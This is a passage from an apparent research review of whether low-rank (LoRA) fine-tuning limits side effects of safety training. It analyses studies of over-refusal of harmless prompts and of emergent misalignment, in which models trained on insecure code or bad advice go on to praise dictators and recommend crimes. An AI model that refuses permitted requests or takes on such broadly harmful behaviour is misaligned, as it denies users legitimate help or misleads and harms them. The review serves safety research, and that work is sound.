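Mou and colleagues found that the LoRA update had a larger Frobenius norm than the full fine-tuning update in most layers, so LoRA did not preserve ability by changing the weights less. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA refusal training shifted the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The LoRA update therefore seems to have acted mainly on the inputs that the training targeted, which is good evidence for a version of the second premise.

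They explain this by the angle between the update and the original weights. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

Random directions would overlap with the original weights about as little as LoRA's updates do. In a space with thousands of dimensions, eight random directions are nearly perpendicular to any other eight. LoRA starts with a random matrix A, which determines the update's input directions, so the low overlap may partly reflect that starting point. Adapters trained on finance and code also overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found less overlap with LoRA on other measures too, but the difference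 was sometimes small.

Developers usually repeat safety training as they discover new attacks, so small side effects could add up. Mou and colleagues trained Llama in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time. After the last round of LoRA refusal training, 1.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. The mathematics score was unchanged at 45.8%, but conversation quality fell from 7.43 to 7.16. Three rounds are too few to show whether that decline would continue.

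### Similar safety on familiar requests

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report a comparison in which safety was nearly equal in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They trained three base models, which had no prior instruction or safety training, on about 11,500 safety examples and some general instructions, using rank 16 for LoRA. The table shows the share of safe answers to held-out requests from the same dataset, the average harmfulness of answers to a different set of requests (from 1 to 5, lower is better), and average accuracy on four tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

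| Model | Method | Safe answers (%) | Harmfulness on other requests | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Full | 89.2 | 1.39 | 32.1 |
| | LoRA | 87.6 | 1.46 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full | 92.2 | 1.24 | 31.3 |
| | LoRA | 92.4 | 1.54 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 92.8 | 1.16 | 33.9 |
| | LoRA | 92.0 | 1.27 | 65.2 |

Wang and colleagues write that LoRA "consistently underperforms" full fine-tuning on safety. Their results hardly support that on familiar requests, where the two methods are within two points of each other. But on the other requests, LoRA was less safe for all three models. It was also slightly more vulnerable to an automated attack that adds optimised text to a prompt. Methods that perform similarly on familiar requests can therefore differ in how broadly they teach a model to refuse.

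The same paper's method starts the rank-16 adapter from directions associated with safety instead of a random or neutral starting point. With this method, Llama gave 99.2% safe answers and scored 67.0% on ability, better than with plain LoRA on both. Both methods used the same rank, so the improvement came from the choice of directions.

### Lost knowledge or refusals?

A model may score low on a test because it has lost the knowledge needed to answer or because it refuses to answer. These problems need different remedies, and some of the most dramatic results above are probably due to refusals.

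After full fine-tuning on safety data, Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU and Mistral scored 6.3%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right option, so a refusal or an unexpected format scored zero. They read the answers and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

A rough calculation suggests that most of Llama's replies contained no usable answer. It answered about 17% of the questions if it was as accurate as before on those it did answer, and about 37% if it was only guessing.

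The other scores also suggest that the model lost MMLU points because of the form of its answers, not because it lost knowledge. Full preference training on safety data lowered Llama's MMLU score to 11.8% but left its mathematics score unchanged at 45.8% and its programming score almost unchanged. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would be unlikely to do so well on both. Adding general data to refusal training raised the MMLU score to 63.4%, well above the original model's 54.5%, which suggests that the original model had also lost points for the form of its answers.

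Wang and colleagues' ability scores also deserve caution. Two of their four tests offer two options per question and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 37.5%. All three fully fine-tuned models and both Gemma models trained with LoRA scored below that. The gap on Llama is large enough to matter, but it could reflect refusals or badly formatted answers as much as lost knowledge.

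Refusals also contributed to the safety tax on coding. The usual software for the coding tests starts each reply with a sentence introducing a program, which the model then continues. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence, partly because it made fully fine-tuned models write code when they would often have refused. They suspect that the sentence explains why an earlier study reported high coding accuracy for such a model. If they are right, the model kept much of its coding skill after full fine-tuning but often refused to write code.

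Refusals probably do not fully explain Qwen's mathematics score, which stayed near 61% even when three quarters of the training examples were general ones. Those examples should have discouraged the model from refusing ordinary questions. The training may have changed how the model works through a problem, or encouraged shorter solutions.

### Over-refusal after low-rank training

The clearest measurements of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 250 such prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench has a larger set written by a language model. The model that Yu and colleagues trained with plain LoRA, described earlier, refused more than a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts.

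Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found a similar problem with rank-8 LoRA. They trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and only 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B then gave safe answers to 95% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B refused 21% and 41%, respectively.

The Qwen model's MMLU score of 71% did not reflect these refusals, because Lu and colleagues scored the test from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Mou and colleagues scored written answers, which can make refusals look like lost knowledge.

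To explain over-refusal, Lu and colleagues measured how much training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. The measure compares the gradients of the two prompts, like the product gᵢ·gⱼ discussed earlier. It stayed high throughout safety training between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them. Training the model to refuse the harmful prompts therefore also made it more likely to refuse the similar harmless ones. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

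This is strong evidence against the second premise for over-refusal. Over-refusal comes from directions that the intended change also uses, so removing surplus directions will not prevent it.

Lu and colleagues got a much larger improvement by first training the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, then running the same rank-8 refusal training. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest here because the extra stage used XSTest prompts. That stage also lowered the model's MMLU score by a point and made its ordinary answers somewhat worse.

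Full fine-tuning can also cause severe over-refusal, and the training data can greatly change how much. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fully fine-tuned three base models on either plain refusals or refusals preceded by a written explanation of whether the request was safe. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Before training | Plain refusals | With written reasoning |
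|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 |

On Gemma, training with written reasoning almost eliminated over-refusal without any limit on rank. It also made the model safer than training with plain refusals did, with 7.9% of StrongREJECT attacks succeeding compared with 31.0%. The rates after plain refusals are higher than those Lu and colleagues found with LoRA, but refusals made up about a fifth of this training data and a twentieth of theirs, so the difference could come from the data.

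Results for reasoning models vary just as widely. In *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026), which used rank-64 LoRA by default, average over-refusal rose from 3.5% to between 3.6% and 7.0%, depending on the training method. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also tested two of those methods, STAR-1 and SafePath, and over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with one and 41.2% with the other. The lower figures are averages over several models and tests, while the higher ones come from one model on XSTest, so comparing them does not show how much rank contributed.

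That model is one of the three in which Xue and Mirzasoleiman found little loss of reasoning with LoRA. They did not measure refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but their training data give some reason to expect such refusals, because every refusal in the data began with the same thought. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* links such fixed phrases to significant over-refusal. Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues tested whether the models became less honest or more inclined to flatter users, which could happen without changing the models' safety or mathematics scores.

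## Broad misalignment from small updates

The argument's third premise is that an optimiser with only a few directions will use them for the intended change. Training models on bad examples is a harder test of this premise than refusal training. If the premise held, a model that learned to write insecure code under a tight rank limit would otherwise behave as before. In several experiments, however, such models also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code.

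Results conflict on how limiting rank affects this spread. In one experiment, broad misalignment was most common at the lowest rank and almost absent with full fine-tuning. In another, misalignment rose with rank. Differences in the data, the models and the amount learned probably explain much of the conflict, and neither experiment shows that low rank keeps a change narrow.

### Emergent misalignment

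Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it. The misalignment rate also depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

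Most later studies reuse the eight questions and the scoring method. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsensical answers. Many studies also use three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, built by Edward Turner and colleagues. Fine-tuning on these usually produces a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code.

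Very small updates can cause broad misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, with α and the multiplier α/r both equal to 256. The paper's rank-32 adapters had a multiplier of 2 and half the learning rate, and they changed many more matrices, so comparing the two set-ups does not isolate the effect of rank. But the rank-1 result does show that an update along one direction can change behaviour on many subjects.

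### The same data, with and without a rank limit

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. LoRA had rank 32 and covered every linear layer. Both methods used the same prompt format and made one pass through the data. For each combination of model and method, they also trained a control model on the same coding requests answered with secure code.

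The researchers asked each model all eight questions 100 times and reported misaligned answers as a share of all answers. Betley and colleagues had reported them as a share of coherent answers only, which gives somewhat higher rates.

After LoRA fine-tuning, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%. The LoRA models were more misaligned than their secure-code controls by 3.3 and 1.4 percentage points, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The fully fine-tuned models did not differ detectably from their controls, and their misalignment rates stayed near zero in all four training runs.

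Models trained on code often reply to ordinary questions with code, but two checks suggest that this did not hide misalignment after full fine-tuning. When the researchers asked a fully fine-tuned coding version of the model to reason step by step, the share of prose answers rose from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned. After 11 steps of full fine-tuning, the general model still answered mostly in prose, and 6 of its 800 answers were misaligned.

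### The rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt then repeated the LoRA training at four ranks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

Broad misalignment was eight times as common at rank 1 as at rank 64, the opposite of what we would expect if limiting rank reduced misalignment. Rank 1 also damaged coherence the most. This pattern appeared only in the largest model. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

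Full fine-tuning on other bad data still produced misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. A 7B model reached about 24%. Risky financial advice produced 13.9% and extreme-sports advice 6.4%. Sports advice ranked highest in independent ratings of how openly harmful the examples were, and medical advice ranked third, so misalignment did not simply rise with open harmfulness.

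Under full fine-tuning, switching the training data from insecure code to medical advice therefore changed the outcome far more than switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA did on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA on medical advice, but they predicted that doing so would also cause broad misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA on medical advice, using the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. On a different set of questions, 26.8% of the model's answers were misaligned, which fits the prediction.

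### Reusing a persona

Drake and Eberstadt explain the ladder in terms of a persona, a pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular kind of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had identified a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or decrease misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar direction by taking the difference between their model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned answers.

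Their account depends on how many changes each solution requires. Learning only to write insecure code may take many specific changes, such as leaving out one check in database queries and another in file permissions. A general shift towards bad character also makes insecure code more likely, and it may take only one change, because the model already has a direction for bad character.

Suppose that the persona direction would lower the training loss by 6 units, and that a narrow solution needs ten directions that each lower it by 1. A rank-1 update lowers the loss most by using the persona direction. A rank-10 update can use the narrow solution and lower the loss by 10, after which adding the persona direction would not lower it further. The optimiser minimises the loss in both cases, but the narrow solution is possible only under the looser limit.

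Measurements of the loss are consistent with this explanation. At the start of training, moving the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, so moving towards the persona no longer helped. At 7B, where the ladder was flat, the slope was close to zero even at the start.

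Training also moved the activations in different directions at different ranks. The cosine similarity between this movement and the persona direction was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. It was −0.10 under full fine-tuning, so the activations moved slightly away from the persona. The amount of movement does not explain the difference in misalignment, because full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA but caused less misalignment.

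### Shrinking and truncating the full update

Another possibility is that full fine-tuning avoided the persona only because it could change the weights by a large amount. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt added the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the model's weights, θ₀ is their original values and λ is the penalty's strength. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every strength they tried.

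The researchers conclude that the structure of the update matters here, not its size. However, the penalty also reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1% at its weakest setting and to zero at the two stronger ones. Because the penalty largely stopped the model from learning the task, the results give little information about how the model would have solved it. The researchers also applied the penalty only to full fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would make LoRA safer.

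They also took finished full updates and kept only the R strongest directions of each. For bad medical advice, keeping fewer directions did reduce misalignment, which rose steadily with R until it approached the full update's rate. However, truncation presumably removes some of the intended change as well. For insecure code, the truncated updates never produced more than about 1.5% misalignment, and truncated secure-code updates produced just as much.

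Even the single strongest direction of the full fine-tuning update on insecure code moved the model away from the persona (cosine −0.12), whereas rank-32 LoRA moved it towards the persona (cosine 0.14). Training inside a few directions therefore found a different solution from full fine-tuning, not a reduced version of the same one. This is a problem for using a rank limit as a safeguard, because supporters reason as if the limit kept the useful part of the full update and discarded the rest.

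### Did the low-rank models learn the task?

By the measure in the ladder, the low-rank models barely learned to write insecure code. Their rate of insecure code was 1.4% at ranks 1 and 32, compared with about 11% at the end of full fine-tuning. A fair comparison of the methods would use models that write insecure code at the same rate.

When the published checkpoints are roughly matched on learning, measured by how much insecure code they produced, the low-rank runs gave far more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning. After 11 steps of full fine-tuning, 3.1% of the output was insecure code and 0.75% of answers were misaligned. Rank-8 LoRA produced insecure code at almost the same rate, 3.2%, but 7.4% of its answers were misaligned. The full fine-tuning run with the weakest penalty produced 1.1% insecure code and 0.75% misaligned answers, compared with 1.4% and 10.4% for rank-1 LoRA.

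The rate of insecure code is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, though. By the end of full fine-tuning, the control model trained on secure code produced insecure code almost as often (9.7%) as the model trained on insecure code (10.8%). The rate may also reflect how often a model answers in code. When Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent code answers in another experiment, a rank-32 model had an insecurity rate of 27.8%. The matched pairs may therefore have learned quite different amounts.

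The learning rate adds to this doubt. LoRA was trained at a rate of 0.00001 and full fine-tuning at 0.00002, although Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried several rates and up to three passes through the data for full fine-tuning, and misalignment never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose. They don't report a similar search for LoRA. Training LoRA for longer or at a higher rate might have led to the narrow solution and reduced the broad misalignment, or it might have made the broad misalignment worse.

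### What else changed along the ladder

Drake and Eberstadt's rank ladder also cannot separate the effect of rank from that of update scale, because they don't report the α they used for it. They used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies the update by α/√r instead of α/r, and they give α = 64 only for their main rank-32 runs. If α stayed at 64 across the ladder, the multiplier on each direction of the adapter fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, and the ladder partly measures the effect of scale. If they kept α at twice the rank, the multiplier rose from 2 to 16, which would make the high misalignment of the low-rank adapters more striking.

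The comparison also used only one training run per rank. With 800 answers per rank, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the fall from 10.4% to 1.3%, but variation between runs might explain part of it. The rate at rank 32 was 3.4%, 4.8% or 5.1% in different parts of the paper, and one of the repeated runs produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. If runs at other ranks varied as much, the smooth decline could be partly due to chance.

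The evidence for the persona has weaknesses too. The researchers derived the persona direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned, so it is less surprising that LoRA moved towards it. Moving towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, about 70% of the slope for insecure code. Since secure-code training caused almost no misalignment, the direction probably also captures something harmless, such as a style of writing. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona about as much on secure code as on insecure code, so that movement was not a response to the security flaws.

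Emergent misalignment also depends on the choice of model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code had produced emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. The general Qwen2.5-32B may therefore be a borderline case, in which modest differences in training determine whether misalignment emerges. Drake and Eberstadt also trained Gemma-2-27B on the insecure code. It produced about twice as much insecure code as its control, but its misalignment rate rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

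Rates this low are hard to interpret even with a control. Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, but 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the control, the same code framed as educational. In the original experiment, the educational framing removed most of the effect.

### Comparisons that find the opposite order

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found more misalignment at higher ranks. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples each. The table shows the percentage of scored answers that were misaligned.

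| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Average | 7 | 23 | 29 |

The rise is large and appears in all four models, although it levels off in Mistral after rank 16. Scores on a truthfulness test also fell slightly more, on average, at higher ranks. The multiplier α/r does not explain the pattern. The paper used α = 64 in its main runs and describes the settings as otherwise the same across ranks. If so, α/r fell from 16 at rank 4 to 0.5 at rank 128, while misalignment rose.

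Undertraining could explain this result, since the adapters covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer and a rank-4 adapter may have learned little from two passes through 1,000 examples. Nghiem and colleagues do not report how well each rank learned the training task, and they trained each model only once per rank and dataset. They also report a single misalignment rate for each model and rank, although they trained on three datasets (sycophancy, insecure code and bad medical advice). Most of the misalignment probably came from the medical advice, since a Llama model trained on insecure code in another part of the study reached only 4%.

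The same paper also tested full fine-tuning on two other harmful datasets, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, with three runs for each model. In every run, between 17% and 37% of answers were misaligned. On subtle misinformation, 12–18% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were misaligned with rank-16 LoRA, compared with 28–34% with full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that low rank had been suppressing misalignment in this model. Low rank may have done so by suppressing learning in general.

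Full fine-tuning on insecure code can also cause broad misalignment, although it appeared safe in Qwen2.5-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. After training on insecure code, the average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 93.2 to 67.7 for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on secure code left both models' scores unchanged or slightly higher.

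Costa and Vicente also trained two large Qwen models with rank-32 LoRA. Training on insecure code lowered Qwen3's score from 93.1 to 61.0 and Qwen3.5's from 88.8 to 53.5. Training on secure code lowered the scores to 82.1 and 83.5, so part of the drop in these models came from fine-tuning itself rather than the security flaws. The study used LoRA and full fine-tuning on different models, so it does not show which is safer. It does show that full fine-tuning does not generally prevent training on insecure code from affecting other behaviour.

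Drake and Eberstadt's account fits most of these results. They argue that the outcome depends on the method's capacity and on how close the training task is to broad misalignment. On this account, harmful advice is close, so any method that learns it will also make the model broadly misaligned, and more capacity may just mean more learning. Insecure code is far away for Qwen2.5-32B, so the model becomes broadly misaligned only when a tight capacity limit rules out a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer for GPT-4o.

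This hypothesis is reasonable, but its flexible notion of distance makes it hard to refute. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the distance in GPT-4o, and the direct measurement in Qwen only weakly separated medical advice from code. The slope of the loss along the persona did better, ranking the four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates after full fine-tuning, though a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same.

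### Training loss and broad alignment

A simpler explanation for many of these differences is that models become more misaligned as they learn more from bad examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad alignment usually worsened as the training loss fell. The experiments used only LoRA, mostly on 32B Qwen models, with several kinds of harmful training data.

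They then looked for a way to train the model on the bad examples without causing the broad shift. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model towards different solutions. For every pair of runs, they checked whether one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Where one did, the differences were small and shrank as the researchers scored more answers. No schedule produced a clearly narrower solution.

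This makes the lower misalignment that Nghiem and colleagues found at rank 4 less reassuring, because weaker learning would produce the same result. If the same pattern holds across ranks, any reduction in broad misalignment from limiting rank comes only from the model learning less, and stopping training early would have the same effect. The comparison of ranks on insecure code looks like an exception, because the lowest ranks seem to have learned least but produced the most broad misalignment. The obvious test is to compare the training loss at each rank.

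The difficulty of finding a narrow solution also fits earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic. The persona account depends on something like this being true. But if the broad solution is easier to learn at any capacity, a tight rank limit is only one of several conditions under which a model can become broadly misaligned.

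Some of the data Zhang and colleagues used were not obviously bad. They trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Unintended behaviour change is therefore a concern even when the examples are good.

### Where misalignment spreads

The training data also determine which prompts are affected. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues combined three prompt topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and wrote good and bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. They then used LoRA to train models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers from one combination at a time, and tested them on all 12.

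Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but it misbehaved less when asked for a critique. As an exception, misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring in both directions, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial data, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks directly. In that model, misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well.

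A narrow test could therefore be misleading. If a developer fine-tunes a medical adviser, checking only its medical answers would miss bad financial advice, and checking only its summaries of financial documents might miss it too. All the language models in this study had low-rank updates, but their misalignment still spread across topics.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a way to predict, before training, where misalignment would spread. They recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training.

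The correlation of −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Distance may also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and these prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. Askin and colleagues also found more misalignment on prompts that left more room for it.

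The format of the training examples affected how often misalignment appeared, even when their content did not change. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as requests to complete a function, and insecure code as requests for advice. Averaged over models and datasets, misalignment was about half as common with the code format as with the advice format. This may help explain why training on insecure code has a weak and variable effect on answers to ordinary questions, and why small differences in training could determine whether Qwen2.5-32B showed the effect at all.

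### One direction or several

The persona account requires a direction that exists before fine-tuning and affects many subjects, and there is good evidence for such directions. Nadaf gave the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers to read under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions in four unrelated domains, including code. Adding these directions to the model's activations while it answered, without any fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

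Fine-tuned models also seem to share components. Haseeb and Tahir trained three LoRA models on medical, financial and sports advice, then looked for the attention heads (small units that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after they replaced the output of five heads with that of the original model.

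| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine prompts, and a lot of misalignment remained, especially after medical training. Still, independent training runs apparently used the same existing parts of the network.

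Other results are evidence against a single misaligned persona. In the Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77). The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04), and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also found only partial overlap in Qwen. After they corrected for directions common to all activations, the cosine was 0.27 between the code and medical personas and at most 0.12 for the other pairs.

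Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had models answer a moral values questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In Qwen3, activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training. A model could therefore behave differently on many subjects without adopting one bad character.

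Of these studies, only Drake and Eberstadt's compared ranks. Together the studies make it plausible that fine-tuning reuses existing directions, but the evidence that a tight limit encourages this reuse still comes mainly from the experiments with Qwen2.5-32B. Results from steering a model or removing these directions during training are also relevant, but they concern a different kind of constraint.

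### What low rank guarantees

Limiting the rank of a weight update to r means that it can change each matrix's output in at most r directions. It does not limit how many subjects those changes affect, since even a rank-1 update uvᵀ changes the output for every input with a component along v. If u points towards a general trait such as recklessness, later layers can produce reckless answers about medicine, money or politics.

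In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual features in the activations of four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They made these changes while the models were running, not through training, but the result shows that a change of the lowest possible rank can affect behaviour very broadly.

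The third premise therefore holds only when the intended change lowers the loss by more per direction than any broader alternative. This was true by assumption in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simplified model, where the only alternative was cancelling faint noise. In a language model, a direction that already links many kinds of behaviour may lower the loss more than the intended change does. A developer cannot tell from the rank of an update whether training has produced the intended change or a broader one.

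A small update can also spread good conduct widely, which is often the aim of alignment fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues found that good answers from almost any one of their 12 combinations restored good conduct across the others. A developer who trains for one virtue at low rank should therefore test for changes in others.

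## Limiting the size or direction of change instead

Instead of limiting rank, a developer can limit how far the model's output probabilities move from the original model's, or forbid changes along particular directions. Both methods have reduced broad misalignment in models trained at the same rank, so they control something that a rank limit doesn't. They take more preparation, because the developer has to choose the prompts on which behaviour should stay the same, or the directions to protect.

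### How far the outputs move

KL divergence measures the distance between two models' output probabilities. For a prompt x, the divergence of the fine-tuned model π from the original π₀ is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. It is large if the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave. Swapping π₀ and π gives the reverse KL divergence, which is large if the fine-tuned model often gives answers that used to be rare.

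Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They first studied a small network that labels handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so very different models could be equally accurate. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for a picture of a 4. A network that keeps these probabilities has a KL divergence of 0 from the original, while one that gives "0" a probability of 96% and the other four even labels 1% each has a KL divergence of about 2.1. Both networks are always right.

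The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting as the loss of that skill. They trained it on the digits with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning on different sets of correct labels, at many learning rates. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted forgetting, using R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

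| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor than the change in outputs, measured by KL divergence. The experiment could not compare KL divergence with rank, because every method produced full-rank updates.

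To test whether KL divergence causes the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least from its original probabilities. Supervised training on these labels gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that the choice of training targets matters more than the training method, but the researchers tested this only in the small network.

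They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Supervised models lost much more of their earlier ability than reinforcement learning models that did equally well on the new task. KL divergence predicted forgetting less precisely here, with an R² of 0.71.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL divergence low because the model learns from its own answers. If the original model succeeds with probability p, the nearest model that always succeeds gives the same successful answers in the same relative proportions and no unsuccessful ones. Its reverse KL divergence from the original is −log p. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this nearest model, but neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions.

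### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. The correlation with KL divergence was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

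The study included models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the 18 KL divergence results it lists come from its two smallest models, which have about 1 and 1.5 billion. Calculating the correlation from these 18 results also gives 0.52, so that figure is not evidence that the link weakens in larger models. The researchers also estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples.

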